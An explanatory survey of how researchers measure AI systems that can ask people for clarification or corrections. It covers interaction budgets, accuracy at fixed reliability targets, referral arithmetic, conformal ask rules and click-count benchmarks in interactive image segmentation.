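# Evaluating whether an AI system can ask for clarification: interaction budgets and accuracy at fixed reliability targets

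## Clarification, corrections and interaction budgets: the basic terms

Some AI systems can pause partway through a task to get help from a person, who supplies a missing detail or corrects a mistake. The accuracy of such a system depends on how much help it gets, so a single accuracy figure describes it badly. Researchers instead measure how accurate the system is with a given amount of help, or how much help it needs to reach an accuracy fixed in advance.

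*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, is a set of test tasks for agents that can ask for help. In one example, a user tells an assistant connected to a database of motor races to count the quick pit stops. The database lists how long each stop took but defines no threshold for "quick". The assistant can guess a threshold, such as 25 seconds, and return a count that looks as reliable as any other. It can also ask the user for the threshold, or hand the task back without a count. Guessing takes none of the user's time but may give a wrong answer, asking takes a few seconds, and handing the task back leaves the user with the whole job.

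### Asking, being corrected and handing over

A *clarification question* is a system's request for information it lacks about what the user wants, such as "How short is quick?" The assistant has made no mistake at that point. A *correction* is a reply that replaces something the system got wrong with the right value, as when the assistant has used a threshold of 25 seconds and the user reads the query and changes it to 22. The two differ in who has to notice the problem. The assistant must recognise that it lacks a threshold before it can ask for one, whereas a wrong threshold remains in the query until someone checks it.

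Adding clarifying questions and corrections into one total hides how many bad results the user had to read and reject. Five questions and one correction make six interactions, as do one question and five corrections, but in the second case the user has rejected five bad results instead of one. For this or a similar reason, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) limits the agent to ten clarifying questions in each episode and separately limits the user to five corrections after unsatisfactory answers.

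Handing a case over differs from asking for clarification because the person then makes the decision. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for mixed teams of people and agents, gives an example of each. In the first, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling one of them, and the support agent asks a colleague a short question, gets the answer and finishes the job. In the second, an agent faces weak and conflicting evidence and declares that it will not answer, and the case goes to a person. *DiscernBench* (2026) calls handing over escalation and defines it as transferring the decision to a higher or external authority. *PassiveQA* (2026), which covers question answering, reserves abstention for cases where no clarification could recover the missing information.

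Some tests do not distinguish asking for clarification from declining to proceed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives an agent the same credit for asking which patient or flight the user meant as for stating that it cannot proceed. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether agents avoid silent guesses, but unsuitable for counting questions, because an agent that always gave up would pass.

A system uses its *ask rule* to decide whether to ask for clarification or go ahead. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) have the system estimate how much a reply would improve its answer to each input and ask where the estimate is highest. Ambiguity alone is a poor guide to when to ask. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but hardly ever does, so asking which Boston is meant wastes the user's time. Asking also doesn't help when the system would not know the answer under any reading.

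Penalties for mistakes can also set the rule for when to ask. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) considers a robot told to "put a bolt in tray 1" in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. It assigns a penalty of 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking a needless question about a clear one. If the instruction is clear with probability *p* and otherwise ambiguous, the average penalty is 5(1 − *p*) for going ahead and *p* for asking, so the robot should go ahead only if *p* is above 5/6. If the penalty for a needless question is 2 instead, the threshold drops to 5/7 and the robot asks less.

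A system may not follow its own stated rule, though. Every model tested in *DelegationBench* (2026) stopped to ask less often when it was acting than it said it should when it was only judging whether to ask. Evaluators therefore have to count interactions while the system is carrying out tasks.

### What counts as one interaction

An *interaction* is one exchange in which a person, or a program standing in for one, gives the system information or a correction. The *answerer* is the person or program that replies. A program in this role can be an *oracle*, which always supplies the stored correct answer, or a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to reply as a person with a given goal and given knowledge would.

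The count depends on who answers the questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions and found that they needed a strict simulated user, which reveals task details only in reply to a specific and relevant question. A more generous simulated user reveals the goal even when the question is vague, which makes the questioner look better than it is.

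The count should include questions that the answerer can't answer, since they also take up the answerer's time. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, a test of web search by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), the simulated user could reply only with information from the original query. When models could ask only one question, 60% to 70% of the replies were "unknown". Many of the unanswered questions were about a region that the user had never had in mind.

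The *interaction budget* is the number of interactions a system is allowed, or is found to need, per case or over a whole test. These are different quantities, so a reported budget means little unless it is clear which one the researchers used. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had an allowed budget of ten questions and used three. Zhang and Choi set their budget over the whole test, so that a system may ask about a fixed percentage of the inputs and must choose which ones. On 1,000 inputs, a 10% budget allows 100 questions, whereas a budget of one question per case allows 1,000.

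An average also depends on which cases it includes. *Drift-Bench* (2026) defines its main measure of efficiency as the mean number of exchanges over successful tasks only. On tasks where the user's instruction was badly expressed, GPT-5.2 averaged 5.3 exchanges in successful conversations and 6.5 in failed ones. The people in the failed conversations would have spent more effort and got nothing for it, so averaging only over successes makes the system look more efficient than it is.

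### The budget-accuracy curve and its two readings

Suppose an evaluator runs the same test several times and allows more interactions per case each time. Plotting accuracy against the number allowed gives a *budget-accuracy curve*. Here are two, for invented systems A and B:

| Interactions allowed per case | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 62% | 80% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
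| Accuracy of B | 55% | 70% | 84% | 91% | 95% |

The table lets us compare the systems at a fixed budget or at a fixed accuracy. With a budget of two interactions per case, A is better, because it gets 86% of cases right and B gets 84%. To compare them at a fixed accuracy, we choose a *target accuracy*, or reliability target, and find the smallest number of interactions that meets it, called the *interactions-to-target*. For a target of 90%, B needs three interactions. A does not reach 90% with five, and its curve has almost stopped rising, so B is the only candidate for anyone who needs 90%.

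The readings differ because the curves cross between two and three interactions. A gains most from its first question and little after that, while B starts badly and keeps improving. Whether to prefer A or B depends on whether the interaction budget or the accuracy target is fixed. A phone service has a fixed budget if its callers will tolerate only two questions, while a hospital that accepts at most one error in ten has a fixed target. The table may not show exactly how many interactions a target requires, because accuracy wasn't measured after every interaction. B meets 93% by the fifth interaction, but four might have been enough.

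The curves of real models can cross too. Huang and colleagues removed key constraints from search queries, let models ask one, two or three questions, and scored from 0 to 100 how much of a reference answer the search then recovered. Without questions, the score was 19.4. With one question, GPT-5.2 scored 26.5 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-Turbo 23.5. With three, GPT-5.2 scored 26.3 and ERNIE 28.3. If the target is 26, GPT-5.2 needs one question and ERNIE two. If it is 28, ERNIE needs three, and GPT-5.2 misses it at every budget tested. ERNIE's lead should be treated with caution because ERNIE also played the simulated user, rewrote the queries and judged the results. The researchers tried other judges, but only for the one-question condition. Their warning that results at one budget can mislead holds whichever model is better.

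A system's success rate does not always keep rising as its interaction budget grows. Deng and colleagues measured agents on simulated customer-service tasks and found that success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate budget, then levelled off or fell at larger budgets. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent. Interactions-to-target is therefore somewhat misleading when reported alone, because a system can meet a target at one budget and miss it at a larger one.

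The *full-information score* is the score a system gets when everything it would have had to ask for is given at the start. It helps show how much asking questions could achieve. In the main comparison by Deng and colleagues, an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of tasks from vague instructions and 18% when it had the user's full goal from the outset. Most of its failures therefore had nothing to do with missing information, and questions can't be expected to lift it to, say, 50%. The full-information score is not a strict ceiling, since the peak of over 21% lies above it, though the two figures come from different experimental settings. Still, asking could help a system whose full-information score is far above its unaided score, while one with a small gap needs improving in some other way first.

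### What the target covers

A target of "90% accuracy" can apply to each case or to the whole collection. Consider software that outlines tumours in scans, with a doctor clicking on the places where the outline is wrong. A target for each case requires every outline to overlap the true one by, say, 90%. The doctor corrects each scan until its outline meets the target, and the result is the number of clicks per scan. Difficult scans account for most of the clicks because the doctor can't skip them.

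A target over many cases works differently. Suppose a system processes 1,000 insurance claims, gets 960 right unaided and must get 99% right. It has to repair 30 of its 40 errors. The ten most stubborn can stay wrong, at no cost to the target and some cost to ten claimants. If the system knew exactly which claims it had got wrong and one reply settled each, 30 interactions would do. If only one question in three lands on an error, it needs 90. (Whether a test of 1,000 claims is large enough to establish 99% is a separate, statistical matter.)

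Averaging case scores blurs the distinction between the two kinds of target. If nine outlines score 95% and one scores 45%, the average is 90%, but the last outline is useless to the doctor treating that patient.

When a system can hand cases over, evaluators must also choose whether to count those cases. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those cases alone. If the claims system decides 400 of the 1,000 claims itself and gets 396 right, its coverage is 40% and its selective accuracy is 99%. If staff take the other 600 and get 570 right, accuracy over all the claims is 96.6%. A company that had promised its customers 99% accuracy over all claims would then break that promise, even though the system met a 99% target for selective accuracy.

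A classifier can easily raise its selective accuracy by deciding fewer cases, so selective accuracy means little without coverage. Corrections can let it decide more cases at the same accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that first detect simple features of an input, such as streaks on a skin lesion, and then derive the decision from those features. A person can check just the one or two doubtful features. In the paper's illustration, a classifier held to a fixed selective accuracy decides 20% of cases alone and 40% once people verify the uncertain features. This checking takes human effort, but far less than a full review of each extra case would.

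### What a plain accuracy score hides

An accuracy of 80% is too low for a system that pays invoices unsupervised. Suppose two systems both have this accuracy, and both may refer one invoice in five to a clerk who always replies correctly. If the first refers exactly the invoices it would have got wrong, its accuracy rises to 100%. The second refers invoices at random, so four in five of its referrals are invoices it would have got right anyway, and its accuracy rises only to 84%. Only the first system is fit for use, although both are equally accurate without the clerk.

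Existing rules for deciding when to ask fall well short of the first system. Zhang and Choi compared several with random choice, which at a budget of 30% gains on average 30% of the benefit of clarifying everything. At that budget, the best rules gained 49% of the benefit on ambiguous factual questions put to GPT-3. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one rule left a small Llama model less accurate than if it had never asked, even though the replies came from a program that had access to the intended reading.

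Scoring the final result of a system that is free to ask does not solve the problem either. As Elfeki and colleagues point out, an agent that makes a lucky guess gets the same score as one that asked to make sure. In *EgoUseBench*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shop and search online for a person wearing a camera. In 68 of their tasks, the request fitted more than one thing in view, and an agent that asked would have been told which one was meant. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 53 of the 68 correctly but obtained that reply in only 26, so at least 27 of its successes came without it.

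## What theory says about the number of interactions a target requires

How many cases a system must refer to a person depends on its accuracy without help, how well it picks the cases it refers, and how often the person is right. These three numbers are enough to calculate the budget for any target with a few lines of algebra.

### The arithmetic of referral

Let *a* be the system's accuracy without help, *T* the target accuracy over all cases, and *r* the share of cases it refers to a person who is always right. If the system picks cases at random, each referral lands on an error with probability 1 − *a*. Accuracy rises to *a* + *r*(1 − *a*), so reaching the target takes

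*r* = (*T* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

If the system refers only cases it would have got wrong, every referral repairs an error, and *r* = *T* − *a* is enough.

For a system with 90% accuracy (*a*) and a target of 99% (*T*), random referral sends 90% of cases to the person, while referring only errors sends 9%. As with the two invoice systems, the difference comes entirely from how well the system identifies its own errors. In general, if a share *h* of the referred cases are errors, the budget is (*T* − *a*)/*h*.

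Now suppose the person is right only 97% of the time. Random referral can never reach 99%, because even referring every case would give only 97% accuracy. A referral can also do harm, because the person will sometimes overrule a correct answer. The average gain per referral falls from *h* to *h* − 0.03, so referring a group of cases helps only if the system is wrong about them more often than the person is.

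| Share of referred cases that are errors | Cases to refer, perfect answerer | Cases to refer, answerer right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random choice) | 90% | cannot reach 99% |
| 20% | 45% | cannot reach 99% |
| 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% | 19% |
| 100% | 9% | 9.3% |

The right-hand column breaks off because a 99% target allows errors in only 1% of cases. A person who is wrong 3% of the time reaches that limit after reviewing a third of the cases. The system's own errors must therefore all fall within that third, so at least 30% of the cases it refers must be cases it would have gotten wrong.

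This calculation assumes that the person is equally reliable on every case, but the cases the system gets wrong may well be hard for people too. If the person gets only 80% of the system's errors right, accuracy cannot exceed 98% even with flawless referral. Evaluators should therefore measure the person's accuracy on the cases the system refers.

A system needs some signal of its own errors to do better than choosing at random which questions to refer. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) uses the length of a model's reasoning, because earlier work found that models reason longer when they are uncertain. A system that refers 10% of questions sends the expert those with the longest reasoning. The paper measures selective accuracy and assumes that the expert answers instantly and perfectly, so its results can show how well length identifies errors but don't account for the expert's mistakes or time.

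### How much a confidence score can save

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses yes-or-no decisions with two thresholds. The classifier gives each case a probability *p* that the right answer is "yes". The system answers "no" if *p* is below the lower threshold and "yes" if it is above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. Muric and Minton assume the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of cases scored 0.8 really are "yes".

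If the system decides a case by itself, it is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). A perfect reviewer removes that risk, so the value of reviewing the case equals this probability. The value is highest at *p* = 0.5, so a system that aims for accuracy should use its budget on the cases where *p* is nearest to 0.5.

A calibrated yes-or-no classifier therefore cannot refer only its errors. It gives the more likely answer, so no case has more than a 50% chance of being an error. On average, it must refer at least two cases for each error it catches, which raises the smallest possible budget in the running example from 9% to 18% of cases. The same limit applies to an instruction with two equally likely meanings, because a system can detect the ambiguity but not whether its guess is wrong.

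Calibrated classifiers with equal accuracy can need very different budgets. Suppose one assigns 90% confidence to every case. Its scores give no basis for choosing which cases to review, so it must send 90% of them for review to reach 99% accuracy. Another assigns 99% confidence to four cases in five and 54% to the rest. Its overall accuracy is also 90%, but it needs to send only the low-confidence fifth.

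Muric and Minton find diminishing returns as the budget grows, as we should expect if reviewers see the most doubtful cases first. They mostly report F1, which combines the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. In one simulation of 10,000 cases, reviewing 20% gave an F1 of about 0.93. On scores from their own record-matching system, F1 passed 0.985 with under 3% of cases reviewed. But they had no correct labels for those records and calculated F1 from the system's own probabilities. An overconfident system would produce a curve that looks just as good, so the 3% is the budget that would suffice if the probabilities were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes.

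### The counting limit

Settling a case by clarification may take several questions, because each reply supplies only one piece of information.

Suppose an instruction has *M* equally likely meanings and the system may ask *q* yes-or-no questions. The replies can form at most 2^*q* different sequences, and the system must settle on one meaning for each sequence, so it can be right about at most 2^*q* of the meanings. Its chance of success is therefore at most 2^*q*/*M*. With 32 meanings, four questions allow at most 50% success, and any higher target requires at least a fifth. The limit still holds if the system chooses each question based on earlier replies, because the number of possible sequences stays the same. It also holds for a better model, unless that model can rule out some meanings before asking.

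Questions with more possible replies can distinguish more meanings. With four possible replies to each question, two questions distinguish 16 meanings, as many as four yes-or-no questions do. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) have a robot use information gain to choose its question when several objects fit an instruction. If there are eight cups, two in each of four colours, asking about colour leaves two candidates. If half the cups are large, asking about size leaves four. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates, so the colour question provides two bits and the size question one.

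Richer questions take people longer to answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, using simulated annotators built from crowdsourced ratings, and timed real people on each type of question. The last column below is the product of their two figures.

| Question | Interactions to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per answer | Total time |
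|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest interactions but takes slightly more time than picking. These budgets are for training a whole classifier, not for settling one case, but in both settings a method that needs fewer interactions can still take longer.

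### What a good prior guess saves

Usually the possible meanings are not equally likely, and a system that knows which ones are plausible can ask less. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, work out how much less for a system that tries to find the program a user has in mind. The system picks an input, the user supplies the correct output, and the system discards every program that would have produced something else. A language model provides the prior, that is, the probability of each program before the questions start. The system stops when one candidate has more than half of the remaining probability. (Programs that agree on a fixed sample of inputs count as one candidate.)

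If the right candidate starts with probability *p* of at most one half, and every answer is sure to carry at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2*p*))⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. An answer that carries one bit had a probability of at most one half beforehand, so seeing it at least doubles the probability of every candidate that predicted it. A candidate that starts at 1/32 needs five doublings to pass one half, in line with the counting limit. One that starts at 1/4 needs two. If each answer carries only half a bit, the figures rise to nine and three.

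Choosing the questions also takes far fewer interactions than checking random examples. To have a 95% chance of catching a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, a user would have to supply the outputs for about 300 random inputs. With one bit per answer and a prior probability of one in a thousand, nine chosen questions are enough.

The reduction in interactions depends on a good prior. If a wrong program starts with a higher probability than the right one and fits every answer so far, the system can stop early and return the wrong one. On CodeARC, a benchmark of such tasks, Chan and Cotterell's method beat an agent that used the language model alone by up to 22 percentage points and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. They also found that the model's poorly calibrated probabilities limited its accuracy.

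A good first guess may not reduce the question limit needed to meet a high reliability target. Suppose one of the 32 meanings has a probability of 60% and the others share the other 40% equally. The system is right 60% of the time without asking anything, but a limit of four questions still allows at most 79% success, and a 90% target still requires a limit of five. The prior lowers the average number of questions because most conversations end early, but unusual meanings still take many questions to identify.

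### When a question is worth asking

The calculations with bits assume correct answers. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a rule for questions whose answers may be wrong. Their agent remembers a user's preferences and sometimes reads a message that contradicts them. It has to decide whether the user has really changed their mind or an attacker has planted the message, and it can ask the user. Let *e* be the chance that its best unaided decision is wrong, ε the chance that the reply is wrong, and κ the cost of asking, on a scale where a wrong decision costs 1. The agent should ask when

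*e* > κ + ε.

If the penalty for asking a question is a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake, and one reply in ten is wrong, asking makes sense when the agent's own chance of error is above 15%. If the reply is less reliable than the agent's own judgement, asking doesn't help even when it carries no penalty, because the reply should never change the decision.

The theorem assumes that real changes of mind and attacks are equally likely before the user replies, and that replies are wrong equally often in both cases. A user who says "yes" to everything violates the second assumption, because they are always right about real changes and always wrong about attacks. The theorem also uses one error rate for every situation and assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the reply. Hossain and colleagues say that their argument is partly circular, since they define a real change of mind partly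 by what the user confirms when asked. They do not offer the theorem as evidence of how accurate clarification is in practice.

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) allow for unhelpful replies as well as wrong ones. Their simulated robot has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, acting costs 11 − 10*p* on average and asking costs 6 − 1.5*p*, so the robot should ask when *p* is below about 0.59. The threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and drops to 0.24 if it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask. The language models they tested did not follow this rule, and their rate of asking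 hardly changed when the cost of a question changed fourfold.

A rule that minimises cost can miss an accuracy target by a wide margin. At these prices, a robot whose diagnosis is right 65% of the time should act alone, so its accuracy stays at 65% whatever its owner's target. If the owner cares only about accuracy, asking one question helps only while *p* is below 94%, because the robot is then right with probability 0.8 + 0.15*p*. With this answerer and a single question, a robot that starts below 94% cannot exceed 94%. In the experiments, models that asked were right 70% to 81% of the time, close to the person's 80%.

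### An ask rule with a guarantee

The rules so far need trustworthy probabilities, which language models often lack. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced an ask rule called KnowNo that guarantees a target without them. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores of unknown quality into sets of options that contain the right one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

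1. A language model proposes four next steps for the robot, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 scenarios, label the correct option in each, and record the probability that the model gave it.
3. They set a threshold that the correct option clears often enough. For an 85% target, the basic rule requires it to do so in 341 of the 400 scenarios.
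4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option above the threshold. If exactly one survives, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

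If new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400, the correct option remains among the robot's options at least 85% of the time. The robot then chooses the right plan at least that often, if the person always picks the correct option when it is there. The researchers tighten the threshold a little so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but the robot asks for help more often. On kitchen tasks, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, and about 87% of plans were correct with both. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, and the physical robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks.

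A guarantee of reaching the target does not ensure that a method asks for little help. Ren and colleagues do report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. In the kitchen, KnowNo asked in 67% of cases, while a rule that added up the model's raw probabilities asked in 81% to get the same share of plans right. But that rule may be a weak baseline. Without help, 62% of the robot's plans were correct. By the formula for random referral, sending (0.87 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 66%, of the cases to a perfect answerer would raise this to 87%, so KnowNo did no better than random referral. This comparison is rough, because KnowNo offers the person a short list and many of the tasks were ambiguous by design, so even an ideal rule would often have asked when a guess would have been right.

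The theory behind KnowNo includes a claim about minimal help, but the claim concerns the average number of surviving options and holds only if the model's probabilities are correct. That average doesn't determine how many questions the system asks. If one scenario leaves one option and another leaves three, the system asks one question, but if both leave two, it asks two questions, although the average is two in both cases. *Introspective Planning* (2024), which has the model reason about the ambiguity before the conformal step, is therefore wrong to take small sets to mean the least human intervention. Ren and colleagues leave minimising the number of questions to future work.

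The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and the person picks wrongly 3% of the time, the guaranteed rate falls from 85% to about 83%. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, it falls to about 72%. A designer who knows the error rate can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but the robot will then ask more questions.

Later work has mostly tried to ask fewer or better questions. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of robots and still assumes faithful help. It also warns that in tasks with several steps, a wrong answer can lead the robots into situations unlike any in the calibration examples, which contain only correct decisions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, consults another language model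 before asking a person, and asks only if more than one option remains for both models. The person can stop the process if no option is right, so the failure is visible rather than silent. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a model list what the user might have meant before it scores the options, and reports that it asks less often while the prediction sets still nearly always contain the right option.

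When two questions would be equally informative, Terashima and colleagues' robot asks about the feature that people find easier to remember, according to a survey of 1,200 people. The robot identified the right object 88.5% of the time, but the method comes with no guarantee. *Conf-Gen* (2026) applies the conformal approach to chatbots. It guarantees, with a chosen target probability, that the chatbot has asked enough questions to make the user's request unambiguous. Higher targets require more questions. The guarantee does not cover whether the chatbot then answers the request correctly.

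### Long tasks and learning from the answers

In a long task, a small chance of error at each step adds up. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a formula for how often a person should check the work. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a stretch of *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*k*. To keep this above *R*, the person must check every

*k* = ⌊log *R* / log *p*⌋

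steps. For *p* = 0.99 and *R* = 0.95, the ratio is 5.1, so the person checks every five steps. The arithmetic is right, since five steps succeed 95.1% of the time and six only 94.1%. A task of 100 steps then needs 20 checks, and Liang concludes that the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task.

The formula applies only to the stretch between two checks, although Liang presents *R* as the target for the whole task. Success over the whole task depends on how much the checks repair. If they repair nothing, a 100-step task succeeds 36.6% of the time, the same as without checks. If they repair every faulty stretch, the task always succeeds. If they repair nine faulty stretches in ten, it succeeds about 91% of the time. To reach 95% for the whole task, the checks must repair about 95% of faulty stretches.

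The formula also assumes that errors must be caught soon. If a person could find and repair any earlier mistake, a single check after step 95 would leave only five unchecked steps and a success rate of 95.1%. Frequent checks are necessary when later steps build on a mistake or make it permanent, or when a person can inspect only a few steps at a time. Better agents need far fewer checks, since at *p* = 0.999 the interval between checks grows from five steps to 51.

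Liang's proportional growth assumes that the agent does not learn during the task. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that does. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Some actions risk irreparable harm, so the agent cannot learn by trial and error. It should be nearly as safe as the mentor over the whole period while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

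Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks its mentor a question falls to zero, there are situations in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that rarely asks gets no answer for most regions and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and these risks accumulate.

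The agent can succeed under two further conditions. The mentor's action for one input must be nearly as safe for similar inputs, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. The mentor must also follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. (For some families, the inputs must also not concentrate too heavily on particular points.) Their algorithm learns which rule fits the mentor's answers, and the agent asks the mentor whenever the mentor has not already chosen the agent's intended action for a sufficiently similar input. As the number of rounds grows, both the share of rounds with a question and the extra risk compared with the mentor fall to zero.

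The share of rounds in which the algorithm asks a question may fall very slowly. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the proven upper limit on that share shrinks as *N*^(−1/(4*n*+2)), where *N* is the number of rounds and *n* the number of features that describe an input. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many rounds with one feature and more than four trillion times as many with ten. The algorithm may do better in practice than this worst-case limit, but the theorem alone gives no reason to expect a small budget within any realistic period.

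## Simulated clicks: counting corrections in image segmentation

The longest-established way of measuring interactions-to-target comes from image segmentation, in which software outlines an object and a person clicks to correct the outline. People use these tools to edit photographs, mark up medical scans and label training data for other vision systems. The person marks spots to include with positive clicks and spots to leave out with negative clicks, and the software redraws the outline after each one. Researchers score a method by its *Number of Clicks*, the average number of clicks needed for its outline to match the true one closely enough.

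Hiring people to click through thousands of images for every new method would be slow and expensive, so a program usually simulates the clicks. *Deep Interactive Object Selection* (Xu, Price and colleagues, 2016) described the procedure that most later work has followed.

### How the test works

The usual measure of a match is *intersection over union*, the number of pixels inside both outlines divided by the number inside at least one. If *P* is the set of pixels the method selects and *T* the set that belongs to the object, the overlap is

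|*P* ∩ *T*| / |*P* ∪ *T*|.

Suppose the object covers 1,000 pixels and the method also selects 1,000, of which 900 are right. Together the two outlines cover 1,100 pixels, so the intersection over union is 900/1,100, or about 82%. The usual target is 90% (sometimes 85%), so this outline falls short of both even though it covers 90% of the object. Some medical work, such as *SAMSA 2.0* (2025), instead uses the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. The same outline scores 90% on that measure, so a 90% target is easier to meet in Dice than in intersection over union.

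The test of one object runs as follows:

1. The program clicks in the middle of the object, and the method predicts an outline.
2. The program compares the prediction with the stored true outline and calculates the overlap.
3. If the overlap has reached the target, the program records the number of clicks so far and stops.
4. Otherwise it finds the largest region that the method got wrong and clicks at its centre. Sofiiuk, Petrov and Konushin (2021), in *Reviving Iterative Training with Mask Guidance for Interactive Segmentation*, define the centre as the point farthest from the region's boundary. The click is positive if the method missed part of the object and negative if it included background.
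5. The method predicts again, and the program returns to step 2. After 20 clicks it gives up and enters the object as 20.

The program acts as an oracle, and it also uses the true outline to decide when to stop, whereas a real user would have to judge that by eye. The first click only identifies the target object, so a score of 1 means the method needed no corrections.

### How the mean hides failures

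Here are the results of two invented methods on the same five images:

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 (target missed) | 6 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Both methods average 6 clicks, but they would feel different to use. C needs few clicks on four images and never reaches the target accuracy on the fifth, while D needs more clicks but always reaches it. The tie also depends on the cap. With a cap of 10 clicks, C's mean drops to 4 and it beats D. With a cap of 100, C's mean rises to 22. The 20 in the table is only a convention, so the number of failures needs to be reported with the mean.

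Failures can dominate the mean in real tests too. *f-BRS* (Sofiiuk, Petrov and colleagues, 2020) tested a network on DAVIS, a set of 345 video frames. The network averaged 8.18 clicks per frame and missed the 90% target on 92 frames. Those 92 frames account for 1,840 of the roughly 2,820 total clicks, while the others needed only about 3.9 clicks each. Raising the cap from 20 clicks to 100 increased the mean to 27.58, but only 11 more frames reached the target and 81 still missed it.

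Their own improvement, which adjusts the network's internal values until its outline agrees with the user's clicks, lowers the mean number of clicks under the usual cap only from 8.18 to 7.81. But it also reduces the number of frames still unsolved after 100 clicks from 81 to 50, which matters more to someone who has to outline every frame.

The mean number of clicks and the failure count can rank methods in opposite orders. *RClicks* (Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2024) compared 33 trained models. On a set of everyday photographs, the largest version of Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) averaged fewer clicks than one version of a network called CDNet (5.14 versus 5.88) but failed on more objects (109 versus 69).

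Some researchers have dropped the click count for this reason. In *TETRIS*, Moskalenko, Shakhuro and colleagues (2024) object that a success on the last permitted click scores the same as a failure. They use the area under the budget-accuracy curve instead, which amounts to averaging the overlap over the first ten clicks. Under this measure, a method that stalls at 89% scores much higher than one that stalls at 40%. But a user can't tell from the area how many clicks it takes to reach a given target.

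The choice of target also matters. *Getting to 99% Accuracy in Interactive Segmentation* (2020) argues that 90% is too low for professional image editing, because an artist can quickly draw a 90% outline by hand and needs help with the last few per cent. Higher targets take more clicks. On a set of finely detailed outlines, the system in *SkipClick* (Schön, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) averaged 6.00 clicks for a 90% target and 9.89 for 95%.

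### Where people click

The simulation assumes that people click at the centre of the largest error. Moskalenko and colleagues checked this with 1,800 clicks from real people. They collected 15 first clicks on each of 40 photographs, then showed other people some of the resulting errors and asked for a correction. On average, the real clicks landed 15% to 18% of the object's diagonal away from the simulated ones. People clicked near the computed centre of simple, compact shapes such as a pizza, but often clicked elsewhere on long, thin objects such as a snake.

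This matters because many methods are sensitive to the exact position of a click. The same researchers searched for the best and worst clicks that a user could legitimately make. On DAVIS, RITM, a widely used network, averaged 86.7% overlap when given centre clicks, 88.5% with the best clicks they found and 78.7% with the worst. Few users would be as unlucky as the worst case, but the centre-click score is much closer to the best score than to the worst.

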